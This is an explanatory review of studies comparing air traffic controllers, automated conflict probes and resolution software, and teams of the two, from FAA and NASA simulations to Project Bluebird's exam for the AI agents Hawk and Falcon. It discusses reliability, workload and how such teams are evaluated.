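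The FAA tried to find the minimum reliability for its own conflict probe in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016). Eight certified controllers, with an average of 26 years' experience, each worked a busy sector alone in 12 runs of 50 minutes. The researchers planned to compare five settings of the probe, with reliabilities from 60% to 86%. When they analysed the data, they discovered that a software fault had kept the settings the same throughout, so they could not determine how much reliability controllers need. The probe had also been less reliable than the one in service.

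However, the researchers also varied where the alerts appeared. In some runs they appeared only on the data controller's screen, as in the operational system at the time, and in others they appeared on the radar controller's screen too. Controllers working alone hardly looked at the data screen, so for them, comparing the two setups was nearly the same as comparing having no probe with having one.

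The clearest benefit came when a controller cleared an aircraft to a new level and then had to take back all or part of the clearance because of other traffic. Controllers took an average of 25.6 seconds to correct the clearance when the radar screen showed an alert for that aircraft, compared with 62.6 seconds when it didn't. An aircraft climbing at 1,000 feet a minute gains about 600 feet in the extra time. There were only 22 such cases, but the difference was statistically significant. In another 12 cases, a controller typed in a new level, saw that it would cause an alert, and changed the plan before giving the pilot a clearance.

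The one loss of separation in the experiment happened while the probe was shown only on the data screen. A controller told an airliner to descend 7,000 feet, through the levels of two other aircraft. The data screen already showed alerts for both pairs. Conflict alert began 24 seconds later, and the controller told the pilot to hurry through one of the levels and then to turn. By then the airliner was 4.3 miles and 500 feet from the second aircraft. "Didn't see that," the controller said. An alert on the radar screen could plausibly have prevented this, but one event is weak evidence.

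Putting the probe on the radar screen also seemed to have drawbacks. Controllers transferred 79% of departing flights to the next sector's radio frequency correctly and on time, compared with 83% when the probe was only on the data screen. Observers with air traffic control experience rated controllers' awareness of the traffic somewhat lower with the probe on the radar screen, because the controllers tended to react to alerts instead of looking for conflicts themselves. The observers could see which screen had the alerts and occasionally helped the controllers, so their ratings may be less reliable.

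False alerts bothered the controllers less than the FAA had feared, provided the radar screen showed only the more serious alerts. The probe gave a red alert when two aircraft's predicted paths came too close, and a yellow one when only the margins of error around them did. Controllers complained of too many nuisance alerts when the older software showed both colours on the radar screen, but reported none there when improved software showed only red.

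Yet some controllers wanted alerts for pairs that would narrowly avoid a loss of separation. One saw two aircraft that would pass about 6 miles apart and asked, "How are you two not red?" An engineer would say the software was correct not to alert, but the controller thought it had missed a conflict. In discussions afterwards, controllers suggested starting yellow alerts at distances from 5.5 to 8 miles. A controller who intends to leave a safe margin may find an alert useful even when the software wrongly predicts a loss of separation.

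Willems and colleagues also devised a way to tell whether an alert was true when the controller had already acted on it. For each alert, they could rerun the simulation with all the pilots' actions up to that moment and none after it, then measure how close the two aircraft came. This method, which can't be used with live traffic, makes it possible to score a probe alone on the same traffic that a controller has handled.

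### How advice enters a decision

A laboratory task can provide thousands of decisions with known answers, which makes it easier to compare a human-AI team with the aid alone. *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 24 people each made 2,400 decisions. The participants were psychology students and members of the public, not controllers, and their average age was 22.

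On each trial, two aircraft at the same level flew towards a right-angled crossing, and the participant had eight seconds to decide whether they would conflict. The conflicts were pairs that would pass within 1.5 miles of each other, and the harmless pairs would pass 8.5 to 10 miles apart, so there were no borderline cases. In half of the trials, a simulated aid labelled the pair "conflict" or "non-conflict". It was right 90% of the time, with its mistakes placed at random. Weighting the reported accuracies by how often the advice was right and wrong gives the overall score in the bottom row:

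| Trials | People alone | People with the aid | Aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right (90% of trials) | 89% | 94% | 100% |
| Advice wrong (10% of trials) | 89% | 73% | 0% |
| All trials | 89% | 92% | 90% |

The team did about three points better than people alone and two points better than the aid alone. This is complementarity, although the margin is small and Strickland and colleagues did not test it statistically. The people and the aid performed almost equally well on their own, unlike in Bartlett and McCarley's dot-picture experiment.

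With the best possible use of this aid, the team would have been right about 95% of the time, assuming unbiased participants. Participants would have had to follow the advice more often to reach that figure, but the bonus scheme discouraged this, because wrongly accepting advice cost them nine times as much as wrongly rejecting it. They knew that the penalty for wrongly accepting advice was larger, but not by how much. Someone who knew the exact difference and tried to earn as much as possible would also have been right about 92% of the time. Apparent underuse of an aid may therefore be a sensible response to unequal penalties for mistakes, and a controller has good reason to treat a missed conflict as the more serious mistake.

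The advice didn't save any time. When it was right, participants took 2.08 seconds to give a correct answer, compared with 2.03 seconds on matching trials without the aid. When it was wrong and they overruled it, they took 2.48 seconds instead of 2.02. People who gained most from good advice also tended to lose most from bad advice (correlation 0.79).

To explain these results, Strickland and colleagues used an evidence-accumulation model, which treats a decision as a race between two running totals of evidence, one for "conflict" and one for "non-conflict". Each total starts at a random level and grows at a steady rate, which varies from trial to trial but is usually higher for the correct answer. The first total to reach its threshold determines the answer. The response time is the length of the race plus the time needed to take in the display and press a key. Raising the thresholds makes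 people slower and more accurate.

Advice can affect the race in two ways. If the aid recommends "conflict", it might speed up the conflict total, which is called excitation, or slow down the non-conflict total, which is called inhibition. Suppose that a pair really is in conflict and that both totals have three units to go. After a poor look at the display, the participant's conflict total grows by 1.5 units a second and the non-conflict total by 1.8. With these invented numbers, the advice has the following effects:

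| Effect of the advice "conflict" | Conflict total finishes | Non-conflict total finishes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.00 seconds | 1.67 seconds | Wrong |
| Excitation adds 0.6 to the conflict rate | 1.43 seconds | 1.67 seconds | Right, and faster |
| Inhibition takes 0.6 from the non-conflict rate | 2.00 seconds | 2.50 seconds | Right, but no faster |

Now suppose that the participant gets a good look, so that the conflict total grows by 2 units a second and the non-conflict total by 1, but the aid wrongly recommends "non-conflict". Inhibition cuts the conflict rate to 1.4. The participant still answers correctly, but after 2.14 seconds instead of 1.5. In the experiment, too, good advice made people more accurate but not faster, and bad advice slowed even those who overruled it.

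When Strickland and colleagues fitted the model to participants' answers and response times, they found strong inhibition and only weak excitation. The estimated effects of inhibition were 10 to 13 times as large as their margin of uncertainty, while those of excitation were two to three times as large. Changes in thresholds had little effect on performance.

Inhibition is a fairly safe way to use advice. Slowing the evidence total for one answer cannot push the other total over its threshold, so the person still needs some evidence from the aircraft before answering. With strong excitation, the advice alone could produce an answer. Participants who showed more excitation lost more accuracy when the aid was wrong.

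### When the aid is better than the person

Strickland and colleagues suspected that people would rely more directly on an aid they knew to be better than themselves. *Automated decision aids* (2023) describes a conflict detection experiment that compared aids that were 75% and 95% reliable. As before, people were more accurate than without an aid when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and they were slower when they correctly overruled the aid. All these effects were smaller with the 75% aid, which participants also trusted less.

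The modelling results suggested that people used the two aids differently. They treated the 75% aid mainly as an adviser, weighing its recommendation while judging the aircraft for themselves. With the 95% aid, the recommendation added directly to the total for the recommended answer, so the aid served less as an adviser. People who let the advice count directly in this way also tended to report more trust in the aid.

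This makes sense given how strong the advice is as evidence. If an aid is right 75% of the time, the odds that its advice is correct are 3 to 1, and a clear look at the aircraft can easily outweigh that. At 95%, the odds are 19 to 1. The participants in the 2021 experiment were right 89% of the time alone, or odds of about 8 to 1, so for people like them the 95% aid's advice would usually be stronger evidence than their own judgment.

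The same odds show why a better aid is harder for a team to beat. A person raises the aid's score by catching its mistakes and lowers it by rejecting correct advice. With a 90% reliable aid, correct advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so rejecting 1% of the correct advice cancels the gain from catching 9% of the mistakes. Participants in the 2021 experiment rejected 6% of the correct advice, so they had to catch 54% of the mistakes to match the aid's score. They caught 73%, so the team did better than the aid alone.

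A 95% reliable aid is right 19 times for every time it is wrong. Someone who still rejected 6% of its correct advice would do worse than the aid even if they caught every one of its mistakes. If they rejected only 2%, they would have to catch 38% of the mistakes to match the aid. That may be achievable, but a person who accepts nearly all of an aid's correct advice will probably also accept more of its bad advice.

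Controllers can't assume that every alert is equally reliable. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes laboratory experiments in which people sorted shapes with the help of automated cues. When the researchers mixed cues of different reliability at random, instead of grouping them by reliability in separate blocks of trials, performance depended less on the cues' reliability and more on whether each cue was correct. A conflict probe is closer to the mixed case, because its predictions get less certain the further ahead they extend. Rein and colleagues suggest training controllers in the probe's strengths and weaknesses, which might make even a less accurate probe useful.

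## Resolving conflicts: controllers, software and both compared

Once a controller knows that two aircraft are in conflict, a person or software has to choose a manoeuvre. In 2007, NASA's Ames Research Center in California compared people choosing their own manoeuvres, people choosing with the software's advice, and the software choosing by itself, all with the same simulated traffic. Homola (2008) reports the results in *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels*, a master's thesis at San Jose State University.

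### How the software finds a manoeuvre

The software was a resolution algorithm that Heinz Erzberger of NASA designed to work without a controller's approval. *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control* (Erzberger, 2006) describes how the program uses fixed rules, formulas and trial and error. It proposes a manoeuvre, calculates the resulting flight path and checks that path against the other traffic. If the check fails, it proposes another manoeuvre.

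The process begins when a separate program predicts a loss of separation. The algorithm first matches the pair to a type of conflict, such as two aircraft in cruise or one climbing towards another in cruise. The type determines which aircraft should move first and which manoeuvres to try in which order. For two cruising aircraft that cross at a wide angle, like the eastbound and northbound airliners in the worked example, the preferred one to move is the one farther from the airspace boundary or from the start of its descent. The algorithm then works down this list, trying each kind of manoeuvre for both aircraft before moving on to the next kind:

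| Order | Manoeuvre | Options for each aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Climb one or two levels, or descend one to three | 5 |
| 2 | Turn off the route and back onto it | Up to 32 |
| 3 | Fly faster or slower for a while | 6 |

That makes up to 86 trials for one pair. In each trial, the program calculates the aircraft's position and height minute by minute, using models of its performance and of the wind. Some manoeuvres fail here, for instance because the aircraft cannot climb that high. If the aircraft can fly the path, the program compares it with the paths of the other aircraft over the next 12 minutes. The first manoeuvre that removes the original conflict without creating a new one goes to the pilot by data link, a digital message channel that replaces the radio call.

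A failed trial can also rule out others. If an aircraft would conflict with a third one while climbing 1,000 feet, there is no point in trying a climb of 2,000 feet. The search generally ended in fewer than five trials unless both aircraft were arriving at an airport.

The algorithm treats most turns as a way of delaying an aircraft. The aircraft leaves its route at an angle ψ, flies to a temporary waypoint, and then heads for a point farther along the route. Let R be the direct distance to that return point and δ the extra distance needed for the delay. By the law of cosines, the first leg of the detour has length

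L = δ(R + δ/2) / (R(1 − cos ψ) + δ)

Eight minutes before the crossing pair would lose separation, the northbound aircraft is 69 miles from the crossing. If the return point is twice as far away, R is 138 miles. At 8 miles a minute, a one-minute delay requires 8 extra miles. The algorithm chooses among angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. It skips 15 here because the aircraft would then have to turn more sharply to rejoin its route than to leave it. At 30 degrees, the first leg is 43 miles long.

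If the northbound aircraft makes this detour to the right, it flies in the same direction as the eastbound one and still passes within 2.6 miles of it, so the conflict check rejects the path. The same detour to the left leaves nearly 20 miles between them, about four times the minimum. Erzberger acknowledges that a delay may produce more separation than necessary, or too little, which is why the check is indispensable. For some simpler crossings, the algorithm first tries a turn calculated to give a chosen miss distance.

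The algorithm normally waits until eight minutes before the predicted loss of separation, because earlier predictions are more often false alarms. If it finds no solution, it tries again about every two minutes. On its last attempt, it accepts a path that is clear for only five minutes. If that also fails, a separate emergency program called TSAFE takes over the conflict.

Erzberger tested the algorithm without people on a day's flights through the Cleveland en-route centre, recorded in April 2005. At the recorded traffic level and at roughly double and triple that level, it resolved every conflict except some between aircraft converging on the same entry point to an airport's airspace. It resolved 99% of these converging conflicts at the recorded level, 90% at double and 94% at triple. Erzberger blamed the failures on a limit of five minutes' delay per aircraft, which was impossible to meet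 when entry points were overloaded. The average delay for the other conflicts rose only from 22 to 31 seconds as traffic tripled.

But those conflicts were spread over a whole centre, which had 5,963 in 24 hours at triple traffic, or about 124 every half hour. NASA's experiment with people put more than half that number into two sectors.

### The same traffic handled three ways

Homola's nine participants were four retired controllers with more than 20 years' experience, four recent aviation graduates who were also pilots, and a student preparing for controller training. Each worked two sectors combined, one from the Kansas City centre and one from the Indianapolis centre. Together, the two sectors contained about 30 aircraft at a time at current traffic levels, 60 at double and 90 at triple.

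Conflicts increase faster than traffic because each extra aircraft can conflict with all the others. Based on earlier research, Homola assumed that conflicts rise with the square of the traffic, and built the scenarios to contain about four times as many at double the traffic and nine times as many at triple. Homola's (2008) conference paper on the same experiment gives approximate totals of 6, 42 and 90 conflicts per half-hour run.

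Participants only had to resolve conflicts. Software detected the conflicts, and the researchers told participants to trust it completely. Each pair of aircraft in conflict lit up 12 minutes before the predicted loss of separation, while the other traffic faded almost into the background. When fewer than two minutes remained, the pair dropped off the list and the participant moved on to the next. Every aircraft accepted clearances by data link, so participants didn't have to talk to pilots.

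In the manual runs, participants designed their own manoeuvres with a trial-planning tool. In the interactive runs, they could also request a resolution from Erzberger's algorithm and then send, change or cancel it. In the automatic runs, the algorithm sent its resolutions straight to the aircraft. Each participant completed 12 runs over two days, with two manual and two interactive runs at each traffic level. There were only six automatic runs, one for each of the two scenarios at each traffic level.

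The "manual" condition was partly automated, because participants had a probe that found every conflict and raised no false alarms. No working controller has such a probe. The experiment therefore compares ways of choosing a manoeuvre and leaves out the detection errors that cause much of the trouble with real probes.

The average number of losses of separation per run was:

| Traffic | Manual | People with advice | Software alone |
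|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Double | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Triple | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.50 |

At current traffic levels, the manual and interactive figures each represent one loss of separation in 16 runs. That is far worse than real control, as Homola points out, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to how safe any of the three would be in service.

Compared with manual runs, advice cut losses of separation by more than two thirds at double traffic and by about six sevenths at triple, and both differences were statistically significant. Advice also lowered the average workload rating at triple traffic from 5.1 to 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated their peak workload at 6.94 after the manual runs at triple traffic. At current traffic, ratings were close to 1 in both modes because there was little to do. In an earlier NASA simulation, where people did most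 of a controller's normal work at similar traffic, the average was nearly 4.

Lack of time probably explains most of the collapse in manual control. Ninety conflicts in half an hour means one every 20 seconds. Dividing the total delay in each mode by the average delay per clearance gives a rough estimate of how many clearances participants sent per run. Working manually, they sent about 41 at double traffic and only 49 at triple, although the number of conflicts had roughly doubled. With advice, they sent about 94 at triple. These figures suggest that people had nearly reached their limit with the trial-planning tool. The manual results at triple traffic therefore reflect how fast people can enter manoeuvres more than how well they choose them.

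Delay tells a similar story, though less clearly. The figures are minutes of delay per run, added up over all aircraft:

| Traffic | Manual | People with advice | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Double | 48 | 30 | 36 |
| Triple | 66 | 58 | 59 |

The small saving at current traffic is suspect because some participants had time to spare and, against their instructions, gave aircraft shortcuts until the researchers stopped them. At the higher levels, the differences in total delay between manual and interactive runs could be due to chance, since some people working manually caused far more delay than others. Advice made total delay more uniform. At triple traffic, the standard deviation was 43 minutes in the manual runs and 11 with advice. Advice also reduced the extra distance aircraft flew for each turn from 11.6 miles to 5.7, a statistically significant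 difference.

### What participants did with the advice

The busier participants were, the more they used the advice and the less they altered it. But they also rated it as less acceptable:

| Traffic | Resolutions for which they used the algorithm | Suggestions they changed | Acceptability, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 73% | 9% | 6.6 |
| Double | 86% | 7% | 6.3 |
| Triple | 96% | 3% | 5.7 |

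Homola had planned to treat unchanged suggestions as a sign that participants found them acceptable, but the ratings suggest that this is a poor measure. At triple traffic, participants attempted an average of 109 resolutions per run, or one every 16 seconds, which left little time to improve on a suggestion that was good enough. Homola thinks they may have accepted the advice out of necessity, and that frustration with the traffic may have lowered the ratings. Controllers can also dislike advice that differs from their own way of solving a conflict, but this experiment did not test that.

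The team relied less on its human member as traffic increased. At double traffic, participants sent the algorithm's suggestion unchanged in about 81% of resolutions and designed or altered the rest, roughly one in five. At triple traffic, they designed or altered about one in 15. With so few human changes, it is no surprise that the team and the software alone had similar results at that level.

### Did the team win at double traffic?

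The data are too limited to support the idea that human judgement helps until people run out of time. The losses of separation fit that idea if taken at face value, since they show complementarity at double traffic but only augmentation at triple.

The software's average of 1.00 at double traffic comes from two losses of separation in two runs, and the team's 0.56 comes from nine in 16 runs. If the two were equally safe and the losses were independent, the software would still have had two or more of those 11 losses about 35% of the time. At triple traffic, the software had seven losses in two runs and the team had 66 in 16. Under the same assumptions, a result at least that favourable to the software would occur about 43% of the time.

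Homola's statistical tests compared only the manual and interactive modes. Homola left out the automatic runs, reasoning that the algorithm would do the same thing each time it met the same scenario, so there was no need to repeat a run and no variation to analyse. That may be true of those scenarios, but an aviation authority also wants to know how the algorithm handles other traffic. The algorithm averaged 3.5 losses of separation over two scenarios, so it must have had more in one than in the other, which shows that its results do vary with the traffic. Dozens of different scenarios would have given a fair estimate, and running them would have required no participants.

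People could also act from 12 minutes before a predicted loss of separation, while the algorithm in the automatic runs acted only from eight minutes before. Erzberger wanted the later start to avoid false alarms, but the experiment assumed perfect detection, so starting later had little obvious benefit. An earlier manoeuvre can be smaller, and at double traffic there was probably still room to make one. The team's advantage might therefore have come from the extra four minutes rather than from human judgement. The later start also makes the software's result at triple traffic somewhat more impressive.

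The researchers also ran the algorithm with settings that may not have been its best. It tried turns before changes of level, although Erzberger had found that trying levels first caused significantly less delay, and it could not use speed changes. It also ran without the emergency program meant to catch its failures. Controllers working with the software had the same restricted algorithm, but they could design a different manoeuvre when they disliked what it offered.

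Participants abandoned four runs, all while working manually at triple traffic. One retired controller abandoned both attempts, and Homola excluded that person from the comparisons of safety and delay. Removing someone who could not cope probably makes manual control look better than it was. It also leaves only three former controllers among the eight people compared, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a team of software and experienced professionals would do.

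The team caused less delay than the software at both double and triple traffic, though the gap at triple was under two minutes in an hour. At double traffic the team also let fewer pairs of aircraft come within 10 miles of each other at similar heights, 61 per run compared with 70 for the software. That may be the caution British instructors expect of trainees, but again there were only two automatic runs.

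At most, the experiment shows that people with advice were about as safe as the software alone and much safer than people without advice. It does not establish that people and software together did better than either alone at double traffic, or rule that out at triple. In the conference paper, Homola judged double traffic "very manageable" with advice, but thought triple traffic would fail the "spill your coffee" test, which requires that a moment's distraction do no harm.

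### NASA's later simulations

NASA's next simulations used the arrangement Erzberger had in mind, in which the software resolves routine conflicts by itself and controllers deal with the exceptions. They did not repeat the three-way comparison. *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) summarises the first two of these simulations and reports a third.

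In the 2008 simulation, at double and triple traffic, the software resolved 98% of the conflicts that it detected well in advance. Controllers handled pilos' requests that the software passed on, unusual events that the researchers scripted, and conflicts that arose at short notice, sometimes with help from TSAFE. Only 75% of the short-notice conflicts ended without a loss of separation, which is understandable when a controller who has been supervising has a minute or two to grasp the problem.

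The 2010 simulation ran at about 1.5 and 2 times current traffic. The software could send turns of up to 31 degrees and level changes of up to 2,200 feet by itself. If a conflict needed more than that, it alerted the controller, who designed a manoeuvre or asked the algorithm for another one. Controllers also had to put aircraft back on their routes after an emergency turn. Together, people and software resolved over 99% of conflicts. The remaining losses of separation were linked to the complexity of particular sectors. Controllers found the arrangement less acceptable as traffic rose.

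A resolution rate above 99% is less reassuring in heavy traffic because there are more conflicts to resolve. If conflicts rise with the square of the traffic, a system that fails to resolve 1% of them will leave four times as many unresolved when traffic doubles.

The same project included three-hour sessions with storms and scheduled arrival times. *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, 2011) reports that 15 active and recently retired controllers and supervisors took part over four afternoons. A related paper by Prevot (2011) reports that more aircraft flew into storm cells when storms grew while many aircraft had arrival times to meet. NASA then improved the tools and procedures and began testing them again on the same scenarios. Homola's original experiment had no storms or schedules, so it could not reveal this problem.

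The 2012 simulation came closest to a new comparison. Mercer, Homola and colleagues, in *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, describe how controllers worked five high-altitude sectors of the Cleveland centre in four stages, each with more automation and more traffic than the last. The five people in the controllers' seats were FAA front-line managers. They completed six 40-minute runs in each stage:

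| Stage | Traffic compared with current | Aircraft with data link | Main help from the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same | None | List of predicted conflicts |
| Minimum | 20% more | 25% | Trial planning, and automatic handoffs for aircraft with data link |
| Moderate | 50% more | 50% | Resolution advice, including emergency turns |
| Maximum | Double | All | Resolves conflicts itself and refers exceptions to the controller |

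The software detected 2,323 conflicts in all, and 25 of them ended in a loss of separation. Fifteen of the 25 occurred in the Moderate stage, which gave controllers advice but left the decisions to them. The Maximum stage had no more losses than the Baseline, despite twice the traffic. It also had the lowest workload, just under 2 on a six-point scale, compared with nearly 3 in the other stages.

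Controllers noticed the trouble in the Moderate stage, and 40% of their scores for it included a rating of "unsafe". In *Investigating the Complexity of Transitioning Separation Assurance Tools*, Gomez, Martin and colleagues (2013) also found that ratings of workload, awareness and acceptability matched the researchers' predictions in the other three stages but not in this one.

These results seem to contradict Homola's finding that advice made people much safer. Mercer and colleagues noticed that the Moderate stage produced about as many conflicts as the Maximum stage despite having far fewer aircraft, and suggested that the controllers' own clearances may have created some of them. Unlike Homola's participants, controllers in the Moderate stage also had to instruct half of the aircraft by radio and run the whole sector rather than work through a list of conflicts. Good advice saves less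 time if the controller then has to read the clearance aloud and wait for the pilot's reply.

The design cannot separate these explanations, because traffic, data link and software all changed together and everyone went through the stages in the same order. An earlier rehearsal had shown that mixing the stages confused people. No stage kept the Moderate traffic but removed the advice, so the simulation does not show that advice did harm. But it gives a reason to doubt that the large benefit in Homola's experiment would carry over to a full job with mixed traffic.

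The results of the Maximum stage also don't show what its controllers added. The software referred a conflict to them if it could not find a resolution with less than 90 seconds of delay, 60 degrees of turn, 2,200 feet of altitude change and 50 knots of speed change. Controllers could also block an emergency turn and resolve the conflict themselves. Some of the referred conflicts may have needed human ingenuity, but the software might have solved others with looser limits. To find out, NASA would have had to rerun the same traffic without controllers.

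### Advice tested only with a person in charge

Most studies of resolution advice compare people who have it with people who do not. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 24 people performed simulated control tasks, half of them in medium traffic and half in heavy. Each participant worked without advice, with reliable advice, and with two kinds of unreliable advice. The unreliable kinds differed in how soon a second conflict would follow, and therefore in how much time the participant had to correct the problem.

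Even imperfect advice improved performance and reduced workload at both traffic levels, and participants remained as aware of the traffic as before. They trusted the unreliable advice less but relied on it just as much, and their performance in this experiment did not suffer.

The researchers concluded that imperfect advice helps as long as its reliability stays above a threshold. This extends the idea behind the 70% estimate for warning aids to software that also proposes a solution. The comparison with detection is loose because a probe's verdict is either right or wrong, while bad resolution advice may solve the first conflict and cause another a few minutes later. A controller who sees the second conflict in time can still fix it.

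The experiment demonstrates augmentation with imperfect advice, which Homola did not test. It has no score for the advice alone, so it does not show whether participants caught enough bad suggestions to make up for any good ones they rejected. A test in which the software sent every suggestion itself would be especially useful, because participants' reliance did not change when the advice became unreliable.

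A later experiment by Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, looked at the moment when advice first goes wrong. It combined resolution advice with a side view of the traffic that shows aircraft by height. An ordinary radar display shows positions from above and gives heights only as numbers, so controllers have to picture climbs and descents. Advice improved conflict resolution performance by 13.7% compared with manual work and lowered workload by 46.4%. The side view also reduced workload and helped participants keep track of the traffic.

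Performance dropped when the advice first failed, but the awareness that participants gained from the side view offset the drop by 30%. This suggests that a display can help people check advice as well as follow it. The result supports giving controllers both the display and the advice, but again only in comparison with people who lack them. Measuring the value of the human check would require a run in which the faulty advice went straight to the aircraft.

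In the FAA's 2013 trial, Hah and colleagues tested resolution advice with 12 certified en-route controllers. As soon as a controller began to enter a clearance that might lead to a conflict, the software proposed a solution through menus for level, heading and speed. Controllers resolved potential conflicts quickly when they had the advice, and most of their ratings favoured it. But the advice did not change their workload, or the time and distance aircraft flew through the sector.

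The lack of any effect on workload is less surprising given Homola's results, in which advice made a big difference only when traffic was well above current levels. The FAA's controllers also got the suggestion only after they had started to act, when they had already done much of the thinking. This makes it particularly hard to score the software alone, because its proposals depend on when a controller starts to enter a clearance and for which aircraft.

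The trial did turn up a kind of mistake that controllers can catch. Eastbound aircraft normally cruise at odd thousands of feet and westbound aircraft at even thousands, which keeps opposing traffic apart. The FAA's software sometimes recommended a level that was wrong for the aircraft's direction, and Hah and colleagues describe a controller working to avoid one. The version of Erzberger's algorithm in Homola's experiment did not apply this rule when searching for a free level. A wrong-way level can resolve the immediate conflict and still put the aircraft in the path of oncoming traffic beyond the 12 minutes the software checks. Counting losses of separation in a half-hour run may therefore not capture the benefit of a controller refusing that level.

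## How well AI agents control traffic alone

To show that a team beats its software, researchers have to know how well current software does alone. Erzberger's 2006 algorithm only resolved conflicts. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute (a British AI research centre), provides a newer and broader measure. It builds AI agents, programs that follow the traffic in a sector and issue clearances to it, and has tested two of them with an exam based on the one NATS sets its trainees.

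### The exam

New NATS trainees spend five months on the basic course. They practise on about 30 simulated exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, then take an exam on exercises they haven't seen. Carvell and colleagues rebuilt the sector and its exercises in a digital twin, a simulation accurate enough to stand in for the real system. Developers could run their agents on the practice exercises as often as they liked, but the exam exercises stayed hidden.

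Aircraft in the twin have to fly as they do in the training college's simulator, because a slightly different climb could remove a conflict that the exam's designers planned. To check this, the researchers fed the clearances from 46 trainee runs into the twin. On average, aircraft were within 0.3 miles and 40 feet of their positions in the college's simulator. In the worst of the three exam exercises, 8% of aircraft were off by more than 2.5 miles or 500 feet, and the researchers checked by hand that these errors did not matter.

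An agent's exam consists of three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watches each one, grades the agent on a four-step scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report justifying the grades. A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and marks each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor may forgive a small, isolated error but not a pattern of them, and the agent must be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

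Passing the agents' exam would mean less than passing the trainees' exam. The agents' exam covers safety, controlling, planning and coordination, but not communication or human factors, so agents send clearances as data instead of talking to a pilot. Agents also don't have to follow the rule that gives eastbound and westbound aircraft different levels, a rule that the FAA's resolution software sometimes broke. The researchers fix the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance and can switch off the wind.

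The grades are useful only if different instructors would give similar ones. Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 runs of about half an hour, some by trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors graded each run independently. Kendall's W, a measure of their agreement, was 0.64. It would be 1 if all the instructors ranked the runs identically, and would average about 0.14 if seven instructors graded at random. The instructors agreed about as well on the agents as on the trainees, so the agents' unfamiliar style did not seem to make grading harder.

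Still, 0.64 is well short of full agreement, and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between any two instructors. Because only one instructor watches each exam run, a small change in a grade could come from the instructor rather than the agent, although the assessor's review partly guards against this.

### Hawk and Falcon

Hawk follows rules that its developers took from training materials, interviews with experts and discussions with instructors. It selects each clearance using a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the traffic. The main rules keep aircraft apart, and a second set shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance, according to Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*.

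Falcon plans each aircraft's whole path through the sector as a series of points with a level at each one. When an aircraft enters, Falcon looks for its most efficient path and identifies the traffic in the way. It then identifies the traffic that affects those aircraft and replans the group together. To find a good plan, it generates a batch of random variations, scores them for safety and efficiency, and generates the next batch around the best ones.

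Both agents took the exam in January 2025, and Hawk took it again in August after its developers had revised the rules. The assessor's final grades were:

| Agent and date | Skills graded satisfactory | Skills graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

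Falcon did well on coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit level. In January, Hawk missed exit levels three times, once by enough to involve two other sectors. The revised rules gave exit levels more priority, identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed level.

That is a large improvement in seven months, but some of it may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises. If the August exam used the same exercises, Hawk's developers had already read detailed reports on how it handled them, and new traffic might have exposed more faults.

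Falcon's and Hawk's January grades may reflect the computer as well as the method. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, Richard Cannon of NATS said that one unnamed agent needed a shorter planning horizon to keep up with the exam in real time. This made it respond quickly but weakened its long-term planning. Cannon blamed a lack of processing power and planned to test the agent again with faster code. Carvell and colleagues give no second set of grades for Falcon.

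### Keeping separation and ensuring it

Falcon failed on safety even though no aircraft lost separation in any of its exercises. The assessor's comments on Hawk are similar. Separation held throughout, but the assessor counted one unsafe clearance, which Hawk had followed up with turns, and six failures to ensure separation. (Carvell and colleagues don't say whether these comments come from January or August.)

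A climb illustrates the difference between keeping separation and ensuring it. Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 33,000 feet, and another at 29,000 feet wants to climb to 35,000. Both fly at 480 knots on tracks that cross at a right angle, and both will reach the crossing point in five minutes. If the second aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will be 1,000 feet above the first after two and a half minutes, about two minutes before the horizontal distance between them falls to 5 miles. A controller who clears it straight to 35,000 feet will probably keep them separated.

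But if the pilot climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute, the aircraft will be just 560 feet above the other when the gap closes to 5 miles. The controller would have to notice this and step in, which is impossible if the radio has failed. The fail-safe method is to clear the aircraft to 32,000 feet first, then clear it to climb the rest of the way after the two have passed. However slowly it climbs, it stays at least 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they pass.

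Errors of this size are realistic. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, compared predictions with a week of real flights by Boeing 737-800s. Their model, fitted to local traffic, had an average error of 566 feet a minute in descent rate, compared with 1,009 for the industry's standard model. Over two minutes, an error of 566 feet a minute adds up to more than the vertical separation minimum.

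Grading the method also gives more information than counting losses of separation. An agent that caused an average of two losses an hour would still have about a 5% chance of completing 90 minutes of exercises without one. Three exercises without a loss are therefore weak evidence of safety, but six clearances that depended on nothing going wrong show a pattern in how the agent works. NASA's comparison of controllers and software scored safety mainly by losses of separation, and by that measure Falcon would have had a perfect record in its exam.

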